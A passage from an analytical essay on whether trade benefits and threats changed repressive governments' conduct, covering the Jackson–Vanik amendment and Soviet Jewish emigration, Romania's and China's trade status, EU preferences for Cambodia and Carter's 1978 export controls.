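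On 18 December 1974, with the Senate about to pass the credit limit, the Soviet news agency Tass published Gromyko's letter and declared any conditions on trade unacceptable. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, was having breakfast with Kissinger when the news arrived. *From the Journal of A.F. Dobrynin* (1974) records that Kissinger was furious until Dobrynin mentioned the credit limit, which Dobrynin called next to nothing for trade between two such large countries. Kissinger then telephoned an aide, learned that the limit was real and shouted at him for not reporting it sooner. He told Dobrynin that the administration had concentrated on the trade bill and neglected the bill containing the credit limit.

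Dobrynin also complained that since 1972 his country had been able to borrow from the bank without special conditions. By Baldwin's test, the two laws together included a punishment, because they took away something the Soviet government already had. They also reduced the reward after the two sides had spent months agreeing on what the Soviet government would do in return for it. Neither Jackson nor Kissinger had intended this. Kissinger had been offering credits that Congress controlled, and the Jewish organisations, which had the most to lose, did not know about Stevenson's amendment.

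Still, the cap may have been a pretext, and the publicised number may already have ruined the deal. Gromyko wrote his denial in October, almost two months before Tass released it. When he wrote it, the Senate had voted once for the cap, but final passage was far from certain. In January 1975 Jackson's aide suggested raising the limit to $1 billion over four years, and Dobrynin agreed with Kissinger that this would not be enough if the other conditions stayed.

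The timing suggests that the cap was the immediate cause. Moscow kept its objection private for seven weeks after Gromyko's letter and let the trade bill go forward, then published the objection just when the credits were about to disappear. More than a hundred Soviet Jews also blamed the cap, in a letter described in JTA's *100 Soviet Jews Say Repudiation of Trade Pact with U.S. Not Due to Jackson Amendment*, though they had supported the amendment and so had an interest in clearing it of blame. Most likely, Soviet leaders would accept an embarrassing condition only for a large reward.

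Ford signed the trade bill on 3 January 1975, and within two weeks the Soviet government had rejected the 1972 agreement. According to Ambassador Dobrynin's journal entry for 15 January, he had lunch that day with Kissinger and Vice President Nelson Rockefeller, who asked that Moscow not increase emigration for the time being. They reasoned that an increase would encourage opponents of détente, the policy of easing tension between the two powers, while steady numbers would help the White House argue that trade and emigration were separate matters. Dobrynin had reasons to present the Americans as friendly, and nothing proves that Moscow acted on the request. If his record is accurate, the American executive was undercutting the law within two weeks of its signature.

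### What the emigration figures can show

The table combines counts from Korey, Freedman, JTA and Perkovich's *U.S. Can Aid Soviet Jews by Lifting a Dubious Law*. Some figures are rounded, and official counts sometimes differ. Brezhnev, for example, gave the Politburo a total of 28,816 for 1972.

| Year | Jewish emigrants | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | about 13,000 | Moscow eases restrictions in March |
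| 1972 | about 32,000 | Diploma tax; trade agreement |
| 1973 | 34,733 | Collection of the tax stops; Middle East war in October |
| 1974 | 20,628 | Kissinger–Jackson letters |
| 1975 | 13,221 | Amendment becomes law; Moscow rejects trade agreement |
| 1976 | about 14,000 | |
| 1977 | 16,736 | |
| 1978 | nearly 29,000 | Arms control and trade talks |
| 1979 | 51,320 | SALT II arms treaty; invasion of Afghanistan in December |
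| 1980 | about 21,500 | Détente collapses |
| 1981 | 9,447 | |
| 1982 | 2,688 | |
| 1983 | about 1,300 | |
| 1984 | 896 | |
| 1985 | about 1,100 | Mikhail Gorbachev takes power |
| 1986 | 914 | |
| 1987 | 8,155 | Treaty on intermediate-range missiles |
| 1988 | about 19,000 | Gorbachev promises time limits on secrecy refusals |
| 1989 | about 72,000 | Partly free Soviet elections |
| 1990 | 213,042 | First US waiver, on 29 December |
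| 1991 | 179,720 | The Soviet Union ends |

The law failed by Jackson's own standard for fourteen years. Emigration never reached 60,000 a year before 1989, and from 1975 to 1986 it averaged less than a quarter of that. George Perkovich, an analyst of Soviet-American relations, concluded in 1988 that the law had not raised emigration and had probably helped keep it low.

Emigration fell between 1973 and 1975, which seems to support him, but much of the fall came before the law passed. Emigration was already down by 40% in the first half of 1974, while Gromyko was still discussing numbers with Kissinger. Perkovich blames the growing likelihood that the law would pass. He also mentions the 1973 war, which made some Jews reluctant to move to Israel, and the jump in oil prices, which gave Moscow more hard currency and less need of American credit. Annual totals cannot separate these causes. They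 also don't show how many people wanted to leave, so a fall in departures could come from fewer applications as well as from more refusals.

The sharp rise in emigration in 1978 and 1979 complicates both sides' arguments. The law was in force and Moscow had no waiver, so a public condition clearly did not prevent the Soviet leadership from letting people go. But the law's text was the same in 1979, when 51,320 people left, as in 1984, when 896 did, so something else must have changed.

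The usual explanation is arms control. Moscow wanted the US Senate to approve the SALT II treaty, so it had reason to please senators who cared about emigration. But preliminary talks about trade and credits were under way at the same time, so the law may have contributed. Korey and Freedman both think it did, although Perkovich quotes Korey as writing that the state of détente appeared to be the dominant factor in Soviet emigration policy.

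The law's promise was also in doubt by then. Even in 1979, when emigration reached a record, Jewish organisations hesitated to call for a waiver because they feared the increase was temporary, according to the Union for Reform Judaism's *Waiver of Jackson-Vanik*. China received a waiver that October, but the Soviet Union did not. Soviet officials could reasonably have concluded that getting close to the benchmark earned no reward.

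After the invasion of Afghanistan, relations with Washington were so bad that letting more Jews emigrate would not have brought the Soviet government a treaty or a loan. This explains the collapse in emigration at least as well as the theory that the government was punishing Jews for the amendment, since the amendment was already law when emigration peaked.

Gorbachev's reforms best explain the surge in emigration after 1988. A benchmark of 60,000 gives a government no reason to let 213,000 people leave. He was also loosening controls on the press and allowing contested elections, neither of which the amendment required, and many more Jews wanted to leave as the economy and public order deteriorated. The amendment probably had a small effect. President George H. W. Bush held up a trade agreement signed in 1990 until the Soviet parliament wrote the right to emigrate into law in May 1991, which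 gave reformers a reason to legislate a freedom that people were already using.

### Quiet diplomacy or public law

Nixon later argued that Soviet leaders would "give more in private than they will in public". Kissinger wrote that they would see a foreign demand to change their domestic practices as an attack on their authority, and could not give in to an act of a capitalist legislature. Several events support this view. Emigration rose steeply between 1971 and 1973, before Congress passed anything. Brezhnev was willing to stop collecting the exit tax but not to repeal it, and he wanted no written record of the order. Gromyko discussed an emigration figure in private, then denied it after Jackson published one.

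Perkovich also argues that Jackson's aide Richard Perle, who helped write the amendment, wanted to undermine détente. Perle's earlier draft would have obstructed the trade deal without mentioning emigration. Jackson stood to win a human rights victory if Moscow freed its Jews and to block the trade if it did not. Perkovich accepts that Perle cared about Soviet Jews. But a negotiator who gains from the other side's refusal has little reason to make the offer easy to accept, and the Soviet leaders knew it. Brezhnev told the Politburo that the amendment's supporters wanted a conflict between the two countries.

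Jackson's supporters could answer that quiet diplomacy had already been tried. Nixon visited Moscow in May 1972, and the Soviet Union imposed the diploma tax within about two months of his return. The refuseniks concluded that he had valued grain sales above their freedom. Seven months later, with the amendment before Congress, the Politburo changed its policy. Kissinger's private request to Dobrynin carried weight because it came with news of what Congress might do, so quiet diplomacy depended on the public threat. Even Perkovich accepts that the mere prospect of the law ended the tax.

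The physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov made a different case in an open letter to Congress in September 1973. He argued that détente needed mutual trust, and that a government could not earn trust while denying its people even the minimal right to leave. Rejecting the amendment, he wrote, would betray the thousands who wanted to emigrate and those already in camps and mental hospitals. Korey credits the letter with neutralising much of the pressure from American business in a House committee that month.

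Korey also argues that the law kept the issue alive for years afterwards, because no American president could improve trade relations without first discussing emigration. Many Soviet Jews, who had the most at stake, supported the amendment and kept signing letters in its favor even though the authorities could treat this as sabotage. Arthur Hertzberg, one of the American Jewish leaders who had dealt with the Nixon administration over the amendment, took the opposite view. Perkovich quotes him as saying that the Jewish establishment betrayed Soviet Jews when they could have been saved.

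Kissinger predicted that Moscow could never yield to a legislature. He was wrong about the tax and too sweeping about communist governments in general, since Hungary gave written assurances in 1978 and received a waiver. He was right that publicity made compliance harder. The threat seems to have been most useful before it became law. Until December 1974, Nixon or Ford could plausibly tell Moscow that a concession might still soften the bill. After that, only Congress could remove the condition, and the Soviet leaders had already been embarrassed.

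The end of the tax does not fit the pattern perfectly. If Moscow had given it up purely in exchange for trade, officials would presumably have brought it back when the trade agreement collapsed in 1975, but they did not. They could stop people from leaving by refusing visas, which cost nothing and attracted less attention than a schedule of fees.

### Exit without democracy

The amendment opens by invoking "fundamental human rights", but it demanded only a policy concession on emigration. The Kissinger–Jackson letters are just as narrow, dealing with job dismissals, paperwork, secrecy rules and the number of visas. Neither man asked for a free press or independent courts.

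When the Politburo discussed Jewish emigration, Andropov worried about losing doctors and engineers, and Brezhnev did not want to quarrel with the Arab states. In the published excerpts, nobody suggested that letting Jews leave would endanger the party's rule.

Jackson's supporters hoped that freer emigration would strengthen other rights too. A study for the United Nations had described the right to leave as a precondition for exercising other rights, since a person who can emigrate has some protection against the state. At the 2010 conference reported by the Wilson Center, Perle said the law had "a galvanizing effect on millions of Soviet citizens", Jews and others. He may be right, but the late 1970s suggest that emigration could rise while other freedoms shrank. In 1978, as Jewish emigration rose by more than two-thirds, Soviet courts sent the dissidents Yuri Orlov and Anatoly Shcharansky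 to labour camps, and President Jimmy Carter blocked the sale of a computer in response.

Letting people leave may even have made the system easier to run, because some of its most determined critics wanted to go. Ludmila Alexeeva praised the law at the same conference, but she also said of Russia, "The only right we still have is emigration." By then Russia had met the amendment's conditions for more than fifteen years.

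### The repeal of 2012

Russia inherited the restrictions when the Soviet Union ended. Boris Yeltsin asked for their complete removal in 1993. In September 1994, President Bill Clinton found Russia in full compliance, so it no longer needed a yearly waiver, but the law stayed in place. Charles Vanik, who co-wrote the amendment, told the Russian prime minister that year that it was "firm as concrete".

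In November 2001 President George W. Bush promised Vladimir Putin that he would work for permanent normal trade relations. Representative Tom Lantos, whom the White House had asked to lead the effort, threatened to oppose the repeal of Jackson–Vanik unless it included language on human rights. In March 2002 Russia banned American poultry. It had been buying about half of all US poultry exports, from producers in 38 states. Members of Congress asked why they should reward such a country, although the ban was unrelated to emigration, the issue Jackson–Vanik addressed. Korey, writing that year, still expected the repeal to pass soon, but it took another decade.

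After Russia joined the World Trade Organization in August 2012, the Jackson–Vanik condition began to hurt the United States more than Russia. WTO members must give one another normal tariff treatment without political conditions. As long as the United States kept the condition, American exporters could not rely on the lower tariffs and other commitments that Russia now owed the other members.

Many members of Congress were unwilling to repeal Jackson–Vanik for Russia without replacing it. They joined the repeal to a measure named after Sergei Magnitsky, a Russian tax adviser who had accused officials of a huge fraud and died in a Moscow jail in 2009. Barack Obama signed the combined act on 14 December 2012. It gave Russia permanent normal trade relations, and it denied visas to people responsible for Magnitsky's death or for other grave abuses in Russia and froze their American assets. The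 new penalties targeted named individuals rather than the country's trade, so ordinary exporters no longer suffered for what officials did. Two weeks later, Putin signed a law that barred Americans from adopting Russian children.

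## Threats to withdraw trade access: Romania, China and trade preferences

Soviet exporters paid high American tariffs throughout the dispute over Jewish emigration, so Moscow was bargaining over a market it hoped to enter. Romania and China were already selling in that market when American politicians threatened to withdraw their access. By then their factories depended on American customers, and many American importers and exporters depended on the trade too.

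When both countries depend on existing trade, a threat to withdraw access has two opposing effects. The recipient's ruler has more at stake than he would with an offer of new access, because losing an existing export market closes factories. This raises B in the formula. But firms in the giving country will also lose money if their government carries out the threat, so they lobby against it. A ruler who notices this will expect to keep the benefit even if he refuses, which raises q and can cancel the effect of the larger B.

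### Romania's thirteen years

Romania received the first waiver under the 1974 law and held MFN status from 1975 to 1988. The United States had a reason unrelated to emigration to be generous, since Romania's dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, kept some distance from Moscow in foreign policy. Still, the waiver came up for renewal each summer, and the Romanian government tended to make promises as the date approached.

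JTA's *Reagan to Decide on MFN Status for Rumania* describes one such round in the early 1980s. While Congress was considering an extension, Romania promised to improve its emigration procedures. American officials went to Bucharest that October and came back without a final agreement. The State Department then announced that President Reagan would base his decision "not on Rumanian pledges but Rumanian performances".

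The clearest concession followed a specific threat. In late 1982 Romania issued a decree similar to the Soviet diploma tax, requiring emigrants to repay the cost of their education in hard currency. Reagan announced in March 1983 that he would end Romania's MFN status on 30 June if the decree was still in force. Ceaușescu assured him that Romania would not collect the money, and in early June Reagan recommended renewal. The demand was precise and had a deadline, the president himself had promised to act, and Romania could comply simply by not charging a fee. But the concession only restored the position of a year earlier, and a government that introduces a new abuse and then drops it in return for trade access isn't necessarily treating its people any better.

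The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, published a series of papers urging Congress to end Romania's trade preferences. *Romania Breaks Its Bargain with the U.S. on Trade Favors* reported that in one year of the mid-1980s Romania sold the United States goods worth $928 million and bought only $203 million in return. An earlier paper described emigration as still "carefully controlled and very restricted" after a decade of renewals. The trade figures suggest that few American exporters would have lost much if Washington had carried out its threat to withdraw the preferences. Washington kept renewing them because it valued Romania's foreign policy, which the same paper called a charade.

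Emigration figures are not enough to determine how much the yearly review achieved, because West Germany was paying Ceaușescu's government to let ethnic Germans leave. This gave him a separate reason to issue many of the exit permits.

By 1987 the debate over Romania's trade status had moved beyond emigration to religious rights and the treatment of ethnic minorities. Reagan shared the public's concern about these issues but renewed the status that June, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Despite Doubts, U.S. Extends Romania’s Favored Trade Status*. He argued that American officials could raise these subjects only because of the trade relationship. This reasoning weakens any threat to withdraw a benefit, because a government that relies on the benefit for influence will be reluctant to end it. Both houses of Congress nevertheless voted that year for amendments that would have suspended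 Romania's status for six months.

Ceaușescu ended the bargain himself in February 1988, when Romania told the State Department that it would give up the tariff treatment from July. *Romania Renounces Most-Favored-Nation Status* (1988), a news report from that month, estimated that Romania could lose up to $250 million in trade, along with access to American export credits. The $250 million was roughly a quarter of what Romania had been selling to the United States a few years before.

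Neither government explained the decision publicly. Radio Romania International has since cited Romania's $11 billion foreign debt, American objections to its human rights abuses and Ceaușescu's stubbornness. He was cutting imports to pay off the debt, so American credits probably meant less to him than before. The demands had also become more dangerous to him, because exit permits removed discontented people from the country, while freedom for churches and for the Hungarian minority would have strengthened people who stayed. Renouncing the status also prevented Congress from taking it away.

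When Romania decided not to seek most-favored-nation (MFN) trade status, it told Washington that it would still allow emigration to reunite families "without relation to economic ties with the United States", as JTA's *Romania Won't Seek MFN Status but Says Emigration to Continue* reported. Ceaușescu was willing to keep allowing this emigration without trade benefits in return, but he would not make wider changes to keep those benefits.

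Hungary's 1978 trade agreement caused far less trouble. Hungarians were already freer to travel than people in most neighbouring countries, so their government's written assurances on emigration required little change. In 1987 Reagan renewed Hungary's and Romania's status in the same message, but expressed concerns only about Romania.

### How Congress came to threaten China

China had received MFN status by waiver since 1980, and for a decade renewal was close to automatic. *China's Most-Favored-Nation (MFN) Status* (Dumbaugh 1998), a history written for Congress, notes that the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989 did not immediately change this. President George H. W. Bush had recommended another year three days before the killings, and no member of Congress introduced a resolution to stop him.

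Congress began to contest the yearly renewal of China's trade status in 1990, after members learned that Bush had secretly sent his national security adviser to Beijing within weeks of the killings. The fixed renewal deadline gave Congress a way to attack a China policy that Bush otherwise controlled. The House voted to cancel China's status in 1990, 1991 and 1992. Congress also passed two bills attaching human rights conditions to renewal, and Bush vetoed both. Each time the House voted to override him, but the Senate fell short of two-thirds, voting 60 to 38 in March 1992 and 59 to 40 that October.

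The division between president and Congress gave American diplomats a bargaining tool. Jarrett (1996) points out in *Profits or Principles?*, an essay written at the US National War College, that they could tell Beijing that Bush needed Chinese concessions to sustain his vetoes. Kissinger had made a similar appeal to the Soviet ambassador in 1973. A president who opposes the punishment can ask the other government to help prevent it, and that government can do so without seeming to obey an order.

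Bill Clinton's victory in the 1992 election ended this arrangement. He had accused Bush of coddling dictators and had urged him to sign the second bill, so nobody expected him to veto a third. Chinese officials prepared for his presidency. *Most-favoured-nation status for China* (1993), a British Foreign and Commonwealth Office file, lists political and religious prisoners whom China freed after his inauguration on 20 January. Eight days after the inauguration, China released Wang Xizhe, a veteran democracy campaigner with two years left of a fourteen-year sentence. Some of the others had only months left, so China gave up little by freeing them.

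John Kamm, an American businessman, was visiting Beijing in these months to ask about prisoners by name. In recollections published by Dui Hua, the prisoners' rights group he later founded, he says officials told him in mid-May 1993 that they would release the activist Xu Wenli on 26 May, in time for the MFN decision. Kamm asked about 20 people and counts nine who received some form of clemency. That count overstates what his visit achieved, because his own account dates the release of two of the nine, both Catholics, to 1992. Xu's case is better evidence because officials linked his release date to the American deadline.

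Kamm also reports that Chinese leaders feared a law more than an executive order, which a president could reverse "with the stroke of a pen", in the words of another Dui Hua account.

 Clinton chose an order.

### The 1993 order

On 28 May 1993, Clinton renewed China's most-favored-nation status for a year and set conditions for the next renewal. Under the White House's *Conditions for Renewal of Most Favored Nation Status* (1993), the secretary of state could not recommend another extension in 1994 unless it would substantially promote free emigration and China was complying with a 1992 agreement on goods made by prisoners. He also had to determine whether China had made "overall, significant progress" on five other matters, including releasing political prisoners and protecting Tibet's religious and cultural heritage.

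The five broader conditions were vague. China had to be "taking steps to begin adhering" to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but the order did not define which steps would be enough. It also restricted what the secretary of state could recommend, but not what the president could decide. Clinton could therefore renew China's trade status whatever happened, and Chinese officials could see this from the order.

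At first it satisfied almost everyone in Washington. The leading sponsors of the conditions bills set their bills aside, and in July the House rejected a resolution to cancel China's status by 318 votes to 105. Dumbaugh reports that most observers expected Clinton to have little trouble certifying enough progress in 1994.

Relations then deteriorated. In August the administration found that China had transferred missile technology to Pakistan. In September Beijing lost its bid for the 2000 Olympics and blamed American opposition, and in October it tested a nuclear weapon. By September Clinton had adopted a policy of "comprehensive engagement", with many more visits by senior officials, partly because his advisers feared that unless relations improved, he would have to carry out his threat not to renew China's trade preferences in 1994.

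### Why Beijing did not believe the threat

China had much more to lose. In 1993 it sold the United States goods worth $31.5 billion, nearly a third of its exports, while American exports to China were $8.8 billion. Dumbaugh estimates that losing MFN status would have raised the average American tariff on Chinese goods from about 7.5% to about 45%. Jarrett cites a World Bank study suggesting that China's exports to the United States might fall by 96%.

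These figures mattered only if Chinese leaders expected Clinton to act. Suppose, with invented odds, that they thought renewal was certain if they met his conditions and 95% likely if they did not. Complying would then have protected an expected 5% of about $30 billion, or $1.5 billion a year in exports. They had to weigh that against the danger of tolerating organised critics only a few years after Tiananmen.

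They had good reasons to put the odds of renewal that high. When Clinton met President Jiang Zemin in Seattle in November 1993, American officials stressed the jobs that trade with China could create. The administration also approved the sale of a supercomputer. In January 1994 Robert Rubin, who ran the White House's National Economic Council, suggested to reporters that the United States should separate trade from human rights.

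American officials visiting Beijing contradicted one another. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 1995* (1995) describes how Treasury Secretary Lloyd Bentsen hinted in January that the yearly review might end altogether. In February John Shattuck, the State Department's human rights official, met the dissident Wei Jingsheng while a Commerce Department official was also in the city, lobbying for American business deals. Police detained Wei and others before Secretary of State Warren Christopher arrived in March. Christopher still went ahead with the visit, which Human Rights Watch judged to have brought him little except public humiliation.

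Beijing also gave American firms reasons to lobby on its behalf. A Chinese trade delegation toured the United States in April 1994 and signed contracts worth more than $11 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *China Knew U.S. Political Bottom Line* concluded that China had ignored the diplomats and concentrated on the business lobby.

On 26 May 1994 Clinton renewed China's most-favored-nation (MFN) status and announced that he would no longer tie it to any human rights condition except the emigration rule in the 1974 law. In the White House's *Press Briefing by National Security Advisor Tony Lake* (1994), Rubin told reporters that senior officials had "agreed from the beginning" that revoking MFN status did not make sense. He may have meant the beginning of that year's review, but if he meant May 1993, the administration had spent a year threatening a step that its senior officials did not want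 to take.

### Who ended the link

Jarrett attributes much of the reversal to business lobbying. Companies had relied on Bush's vetoes and, Jarrett writes, citing the political scientist David Lampton's 1994 article on the end of linkage, felt ignored by Clinton in 1993. After the order made the threat to their trade real, the US Chamber of Commerce and other groups campaigned for a year, arguing that American companies improved conditions for Chinese workers. In April 1994 the heads of more than 400 companies in California, a state Clinton needed for re-election, wrote to him in favour of renewal. China was the largest single customer of Seattle-based Boeing, and the city's congressman collected signatures from 105 colleagues.

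Policymaking inside the government changed just as much. In 1993 the State Department and the National Security Council wrote most of the policy. By 1994 the Treasury, the Commerce and Agriculture departments, the trade representative and Rubin's council had joined the discussion, and in March the White House took over a policy review from the State Department. In the title of his article, Lampton called the period "the Age of the Finance Minister".

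Goldman (1995) disagrees that specific business pressure caused the reversal, and attributes it to changed attitudes among the people concerned with commerce, human rights and security. The RAND study, *Managing Policy Toward China Under Clinton*, drew on confidential interviews in Congress and the executive branch. Its account is plausible, even though officials have an obvious reason to deny that lobbyists influenced them. If Clinton's advisers had already come to regard trade with China as a national interest, no particular letter or company need have changed his mind.

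Supporters of renewal also cited security, because Washington wanted Chinese help over North Korea's nuclear programme and China could veto resolutions in the UN Security Council. But Tony Lake, Clinton's national security adviser, said on the day of the decision that China would base its Korea policy on its own interests, and Human Rights Watch later wrote that the renewal had made no difference to that policy.

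Clinton gave his own explanation in the White House's *President Clinton Press Conference on Human Rights in China, 1994* (1994). He said that a great country would hesitate to take even the right steps if each one looked like obedience to a foreign power, and that no other government had joined the United States. Both points were sound, but they had been just as true in May 1993.

Revoking the status would also have hurt businesses that were not the intended target. About 70% of Chinese exports to the United States passed through Hong Kong, and firms with foreign investors accounted for 39% of China's foreign trade. Members of Congress had tried to avoid this problem with bills aimed only at state-owned enterprises, and after Clinton's reversal some members proposed sanctions on about $5 billion of Chinese exports. The House rejected that bill by 270 votes to 158. Clinton settled for a ban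 on imports of Chinese guns and ammunition, a trade worth about $200 million a year.

### What China conceded

The table sets the order's conditions beside the position a year later, as Clinton and Human Rights Watch described it.

| Condition | Position in May 1994 |
|---|---|
| Free emigration (mandatory) | China had resolved the outstanding cases, about a dozen |
| Prison labour agreement (mandatory) | New agreement with deadlines for settling disputes |
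| Steps towards the Universal Declaration | China stated that it would adhere; police confined academics who appealed for human rights |
| Release of political prisoners | Several prominent releases; new arrests from late February |
| Humane treatment of prisoners | Talks with the Red Cross on prison visits stopped in April |
| Protection of Tibet's heritage | Some information on Tibetan prisoners; repression continued |
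| Foreign broadcasts | Talks about jamming, without a settlement |

China did the most to meet the two mandatory conditions, which were also the narrowest. Meeting them did not help anyone organise against the Communist Party. On the broader conditions, it offered statements and talks, and released a few individuals.

The timing of the releases matched the American schedule for renewing China's trade status. Wang Juntao and Chen Ziming, whom the authorities had blamed for organising the 1989 protests, left prison on medical parole in April and May 1994. According to Dui Hua, Chinese officials told Kamm that their release was part of a "special arrangement". Lake said that Wang would not have been free without Clinton's executive order. After Clinton renewed the trade status, releases "all but ceased", in Human Rights Watch's words, and the long-delayed trials of fifteen Beijing dissidents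 began.

This timing is good evidence that the threat produced the releases. Human Rights Watch had favoured keeping the pressure on, but that does not make the dates it reported less reliable. It also found that arrests increased from early March, when support in Washington for the conditions was visibly fading. Other events complicate the pattern. China freed Wei Jingsheng in September 1993, six months before the end of his fifteen-year sentence, while Beijing was bidding for the Olympics. Police detained him again within seven months.

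Cooper Drury and Yitan Li examined the American threats in a 2006 article in *Foreign Policy Analysis*, whose subtitle, "Failing to Leverage Better Human Rights", sums up the result. The prisoner releases are consistent with this, since a government that frees two famous prisoners and arrests nineteen activists has responded to pressure without becoming less repressive. Foreign Affairs' *How America Can Stop Getting Played by China* (2026) goes further and describes Beijing as having largely ignored the conditions. That is fair for the broad conditions but gives too little weight to the releases.

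Lake had asked critics to judge the new policy in a year or two. By the end of 1994 Human Rights Watch considered it "all form and little substance". Congress did not return to the old policy. The House rejected attempts to cancel China's status by wide margins in 1996, 1997 and 1998, and in 2000 Congress agreed to make the status permanent once China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO), which it did in 2001.

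### The cost of keeping the lever

Until then, firms investing in China faced the uncertainty of yearly renewal. The political scientist Allison Carnegie has built a general theory about this kind of risk. In *States Held Hostage* (2014), she defines a political hold-up problem as one in which a state passes up a productive investment because the investment would make it easier for another state to coerce it.

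The argument is that a factory designed for one foreign market is worth much less if that market closes. Once the factory is built, the foreign government can therefore demand political concessions for keeping the market open. The exporting state foresees this and avoids depending so heavily on that market, and both countries lose trade that would have benefited them. The danger is greatest between states with different political systems and no alliance, because they have the most to demand of each other.

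WTO membership reduces the danger, because a member can bring a case against another that attaches political conditions to normal tariffs. If Carnegie is right, joining should increase trade most between politically dissimilar states, which is what she found in her statistical tests. She also found that membership raised investment in fixed capital and trade in goods that depend heavily on contracts, where a sudden change of terms would hurt a buyer or seller most. These results support the proposed mechanism as well as the overall effect, but they are weaker evidence that membership caused the increases, since governments may admit a rival when relations are already improving, as Washington did with China.

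The law of 2000 left the tariffs that Chinese exporters paid much as they were and removed only the threat of higher ones, so China's case isolates the effect of the threat unusually well. The economists Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão estimated in 2017 that the reduced threat of a trade war could account for more than a third of the growth in China's exports to the United States between 2000 and 2005. Rubin had made the same point from the American side in 1994, when he said that uncertainty had held companies back from developing markets in China.

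A giver that keeps access revocable to preserve its leverage therefore loses trade, which keeps B small. Making access permanent lets B grow, but the giver can then no longer withdraw it without breaking its own commitments.

Carnegie (2015), in *Reduced Effectiveness of Coercion*, argues that institutions such as the WTO encourage investment but lead governments to use coercion in other areas of policy. For example, Congress attached the Magnitsky penalties when it gave Russia permanent tariff status. WTO membership also does not fully protect trade access. Since 2018 the United States has imposed steep new tariffs on Chinese goods, although both countries are members.

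### Human rights clauses in trade agreements

Some governments write the political condition into a lasting trade agreement instead of reviewing it every year. Emilie Hafner-Burton's *Trading Human Rights* (2005) tested whether this works, using data on 177 states from 1972 to 2002. It distinguished "hard" standards, which make market access or other benefits depend on respect for human rights, from "soft" standards, which only declare support for those rights. Governments that joined agreements with hard standards often became less repressive. Soft standards made no systematic difference, and neither did human rights treaties, which offer no benefits that can be withdrawn.

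Her explanation is that money changes what a repressive government has reason to do, even if its beliefs stay the same. But governments that expect to be punished may not sign. Gabriele Spilker raised this problem in 2012, and in 2013 she and Tobias Böhmelt re-examined the question and found that hard standards had little effect once they accounted for which governments signed.

Their result seriously weakens the claim that such clauses reform governments. But it is an average across many countries, and a real threat of suspension may still have changed a decision in a few of them. A clause may also do some good by keeping the worst governments out of an agreement, though that doesn't help the people those governments rule.

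### Cambodia's opposition party

WTO rules also allow rich countries to charge poor ones less than the MFN rate. These trade preferences are voluntary, so the giver can attach conditions and withdraw them. The EU had withdrawn preferences from Myanmar in 1997, Belarus in 2007 and Sri Lanka in 2010 before it turned to Cambodia, which depended on them far more than most recipients. Under the EU's scheme for the poorest countries, Cambodia paid no duty on anything it sold to the EU except arms. In 2018 those sales were worth more than €5 billion, mostly from clothes and shoes.

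In November 2017 Cambodia's Supreme Court dissolved the main opposition party, which had won about 44% of the vote in both the last national election and the local elections that June. The party of Hun Sen, prime minister since 1985, then won every seat in the 2018 election. The European Commission began the formal procedure for withdrawing Cambodia's trade preferences in February 2019. A year later it decided to restore ordinary tariffs on about a fifth of Cambodia's exports to the EU, worth around €1 billion a year, and the change took effect in August 2020.

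The threat produced one visible concession. In November 2019, as the Commission was finishing its preliminary findings, a Cambodian court released the opposition leader Kem Sokha from house arrest, but he still faced a treason trial and could not take part in politics. The government did not restore his party, and in March 2023, with the tariffs in place, a court sentenced him to 27 years of house arrest.

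Unlike Clinton, the EU carried out its threat, so doubt that it would act cannot fully explain why Cambodia did not give in. The EU did leave four-fifths of the trade untouched, partly to protect garment workers, who had no say in dissolving the opposition party and would have been the first to lose their jobs. China offered Cambodia some compensation and signed a free-trade agreement with it in October 2020. Even full withdrawal might have failed, because Hun Sen would have had to let a party with 44% of the vote back onto the ballot, while most of the losses from higher tariffs fell on factory owners and their employees.

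## Technology licences and staged relief: the Soviet Union in 1978 and Poland in the 1980s

A ruler who will not let an opposition party compete may still release some of its members from prison, since the police can arrest them again, as China's police did with Wei Jingsheng. The United States sought better treatment for dissidents in two Cold War cases. In 1978 it refused the Soviet Union a computer and threatened to withhold oil equipment. Between 1981 and 1987 it withdrew benefits from Poland and then restored them in stages.

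### A computer for TASS

In July 1978 Soviet courts convicted two well-known dissidents. Alexander Ginzburg, who had run a fund for the families of political prisoners, was sentenced to eight years. Anatoly Shcharansky, a campaigner for Jewish emigration, was sentenced to thirteen years on a charge of spying for the United States. Within days President Carter cancelled the sale of a $6.8 million Sperry Univac computer to TASS, the Soviet news agency, which wanted it for the 1980 Moscow Olympics. He also required a licence for all exports of equipment for finding and producing oil and gas, so that he could block any sale.

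His advisers disagreed about whether this would achieve anything, according to Time's *Is trade a good weapon?*. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, argued that the Soviet Union faced an energy shortage and depended on American technology, so a ban could win political concessions. Juanita Kreps, the commerce secretary, thought Moscow would buy elsewhere. One official asked whether the Russians would really "free dissidents over a computer that they could buy from the French".

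The official was right about the French. The West German and British governments discouraged their own firms from bidding for the contract, but a group of French companies won it with a $20 million package of computers and software. The Moscow Times' *Bull Treads Cautiously in Computer Market* traced the French firm Bull's business with the Russian government back to this sale. Carter later reversed his refusal, but too late for Sperry to win the contract. The refusal may have delayed TASS, since the French system was not due to be fully working until 1981, after the Games. But the American computer was not especially valuable. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979), a study for Congress, notes that the supplier had already reduced its capabilities to make it safer to export.

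Oil equipment mattered more to Moscow. *Soviet Energy Availability and U.S. Policy*, a later study by the same office, finds that Carter's licensing rule assumed the Soviet Union urgently needed this equipment and could get most of it only from the United States. The first assumption was largely true, but the second held for only a few products, such as electric submersible pumps and some of the devices that prevent blowouts. The Soviet Union had already bought most of the important equipment it would need until the mid-1980s, so an American embargo would have done little harm at first.

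Carter then approved the largest sale in question, a $144 million plant for making drill bits that Dresser Industries of Dallas had contracted to build for the Soviets. Senator Jackson wanted to stop the deal, but JTA's *Carter Takes Economic Action Against the Soviet Union* reported in July that it would probably go ahead. Carter allowed it on 6 September, according to *Technology Transfers to Russia* by the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly. Soviet officials had learned within two months that they could imprison Shcharansky and still receive the plant.

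Bailey (1982), in *Strategic Technology Transfer*, told his superiors on the National Security Council staff that the Soviets still couldn't make a decent drill bit but were using the Dresser technology in armour-piercing ammunition. Specialists had disputed the Dresser plant's military value before the sale, so his claim needs some caution. The Office of Technology Assessment doubted that Washington could recover exported computers or effectively punish their misuse. It thought ending maintenance would have limited effect and hardly anyone would believe a threat to reclaim them.

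### What happened to the prisoners

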